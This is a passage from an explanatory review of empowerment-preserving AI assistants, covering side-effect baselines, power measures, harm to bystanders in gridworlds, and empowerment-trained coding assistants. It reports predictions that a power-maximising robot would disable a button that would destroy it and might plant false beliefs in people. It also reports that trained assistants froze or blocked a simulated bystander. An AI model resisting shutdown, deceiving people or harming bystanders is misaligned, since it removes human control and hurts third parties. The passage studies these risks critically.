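If E becomes four times as large, the guaranteed minimum for J doubles. The proof assumes that a horizon is long enough, that every state is reachable, and that the person is Boltzmann-rational, as Brown and Young assumed of their agents. It also assumes that the person's reward is equally likely to be any reward in a broad family covering all states. J is therefore an average over many possible people or purposes, so a particular person may gain nothing. Raising the minimum also doesn't necessarily raise the reward itself.

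In the block world with two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than AvE but reached similar rewards. With more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues then tested assistance in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated cook that had learned by imitation. The table gives the average rewards in three kitchens.

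| Kitchen | New method | Inferring the person's reward | AvE | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full. No real people took part in these tests. The assistant also has to observe the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a game.

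### Which possible goals count

Someone still has to decide what counts as a possible goal, even though these methods don't require anyone to list side effects or name a goal. If all states are equally likely goals, how much an irreversible change matters depends on how many states it rules out. Suppose a robot's description of an office records whether a vase is whole and whether an old envelope is whole. Breaking the vase and tearing the envelope each rule out half of the states, so the robot has equal reason to avoid them. If the description leaves out the vase, the robot has no reason to protect it.

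Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from people which future tasks are likely. This would again require some human judgement, but people would only have to say which kinds of task matter, rather than foresee every accident.

Empowerment needs no list of tasks because it measures only how much choice there is, but it therefore misses changes in which options are available. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent could replace some options with the same number of different ones without changing empowerment. For example, a person who lost access to the kitchen and gained access to a storeroom would be equally empowered.

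In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) define power directly by the goals a person can attain, and require only that every state satisfies at least one possible goal. They suggest that a robot could start by weighting all goals equally and gradually give more weight to those the person seems to have, which would combine empowerment with goal inference. They also warn that a badly chosen set of goals could make a robot's plans look better than they are.

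### What would have happened otherwise

The designer also has to choose the baseline. Doing nothing is a sensible default for a robot in an office, but not for one that is driving a car or holding a ladder. Krakovna and colleagues leave open which baseline to use.

The paper compares two ways of applying a baseline. Its own method runs the baseline from the start of the episode, while some earlier methods restart it at each step. In one example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door again. If the baseline restarts at each step, then once the door is open, the vase breaks in the baseline too, so the agent no longer has a reason to close the door. A baseline that runs from the start of the episode still compares the outcome with a closed door and an intact vase.

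That version can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose the agent's task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. After collecting the reward, the agent has a reason to put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have been there by default. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for states in which the vase is safe, so that putting it back forfeits the reward.

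### When a person doesn't want more options

Pursuing a goal often means giving up others. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has fewer choices of where to go on holiday after having a child. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason.

Too many options can also make it harder to get any of them. Heitzig and Potham take this into account by defining a person's power as

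I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ.

C_g is the probability that the person reaches goal g, discounted for delay, under a model of how people actually behave. They recommend ζ = 2, which favours reliable options. Two certain goals contribute 2 to the sum, while four goals with a 50% chance each contribute 1.

Suppose a person who sometimes makes mistakes chooses from a menu of k options and picks the intended one with probability e²/(e² + k − 1). With 6 options, they succeed about 60% of the time and have about 1.1 bits of power. With 20 options, they succeed 28% of the time and have about 0.65 bits. A robot that maximises the person's power would therefore offer about 6 options.

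This deals with confusing menus but only partly with the family's case. Heitzig and Potham argue that their robot would eventually carry out an irreversible request, because otherwise the person could never attain the goal that requires it. The robot might ask for confirmation first. In an example where the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the best policy is to ask once. But a measure that counts all goals equally can't represent that the family wants a child more than a choice of holidays. A more direct answer is to keep the weight on empowerment small, or to combine empowerment with what the person has said they want.

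Heitzig and Potham's analysis also predicts some behaviour that people may not want. The robot would usually let a person pause it, but would probably disable a button that would destroy it, because the person would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them coordinate. The paper contains no experiments, so these are predictions from simplified models, but they suggest that a robot could increase people's measured power while overriding their decisions about the robot itself.

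### When helping one person costs another

An assistant that serves one person can reduce what others are able to do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 5-by-5 grids with an assistant, its user and a bystander. Both people were simulated and headed for their own goals, and the assistant could move boxes that blocked their way. The researchers define the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's total effective empowerment is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random.

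They tested assistants of increasing capability in 100 random layouts each. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

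The difference between the objectives was statistically significant only for the two most capable assistants. The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant predicted the user's future assuming that the bystander would move at random, so it may have had less incentive to prevent that movement. It still caused harm in other ways, such as standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode.

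These percentages depend partly on the reference assistant. In one layout, boxes trapped the bystander in a corner, and the trained assistant left the boxes in place. That counts as disempowerment because the reference assistant acts randomly and would sometimes have moved a box. If the reference were an assistant that did nothing, leaving the boxes in place would not count as disempowerment.

A possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant trained only for the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. To compute the sum, the assistant also has to know what actions each bystander can take, and someone has to decide how much weight to give each person's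 empowerment.

A plain sum doesn't distinguish between two people with 2 bits each and two people with 3 bits and 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham instead combine individual powers I_h as

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h).

With ξ = 1, the equal case scores 1 and the unequal one about 0.68. A larger ξ better protects people with little power. With ξ = 2, for example, no increase for three other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking someone's last bit of choice. This makes the trade-off explicit, but the designer still has to choose ξ.

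### Empowerment in language-model assistants

Training on people's preferences may not protect their ability to act for themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people prefer, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Selecting more strongly for answers with high scores from the model neither reduced nor substantially increased the share that were disempowering. The study suggests that people may prefer such answers in the short term and recommends including empowerment in the training signal.

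Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, did this for an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. Code that is easy to predict gives the programmer little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should write it and stop where a real choice begins. To create training examples, the researchers take a program, cut it at a random point, and use a language model π̂ to decide how much of the next part to keep. They keep the longest continuation for which

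−log₂ π̂(continuation | text so far) < η.

Suppose η is 1, so the continuation must have a probability above 0.5. If the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the first three together have a probability of 0.77 and all four have 0.38. The example therefore ends after the third piece. The assistant then learns to imitate these examples, without reinforcement learning or human ratings.

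In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained one limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. In tests with a simulated programmer, one version of the assistant succeeded more than twice as often as the best alternative. The language model that simulated the programmer had also generated the training programs, which may have helped, but the method also led to more solved problems when a different model simulated the programmer.

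All the tests used competition problems, which differ from everyday programming. Predictability is also only a rough proxy for empowerment. It gives an upper bound on how much the programmer's next token can influence the result, and a predictable line can still contain a mistake that matters.

Even an accurate measure would have to specify whether the person should have more control now or later. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether assistants support people's agency. In one test, a student asks for help with a question without being told the answer, and an assistant scores well if it helps the student work it out. *HumanAgencyBench* connects learning with empowerment because learning increases what a person can do later. An assistant that fills in every predictable line of code saves an experienced programmer time, but it could deprive a beginner of the practice needed to write those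 lines alone.
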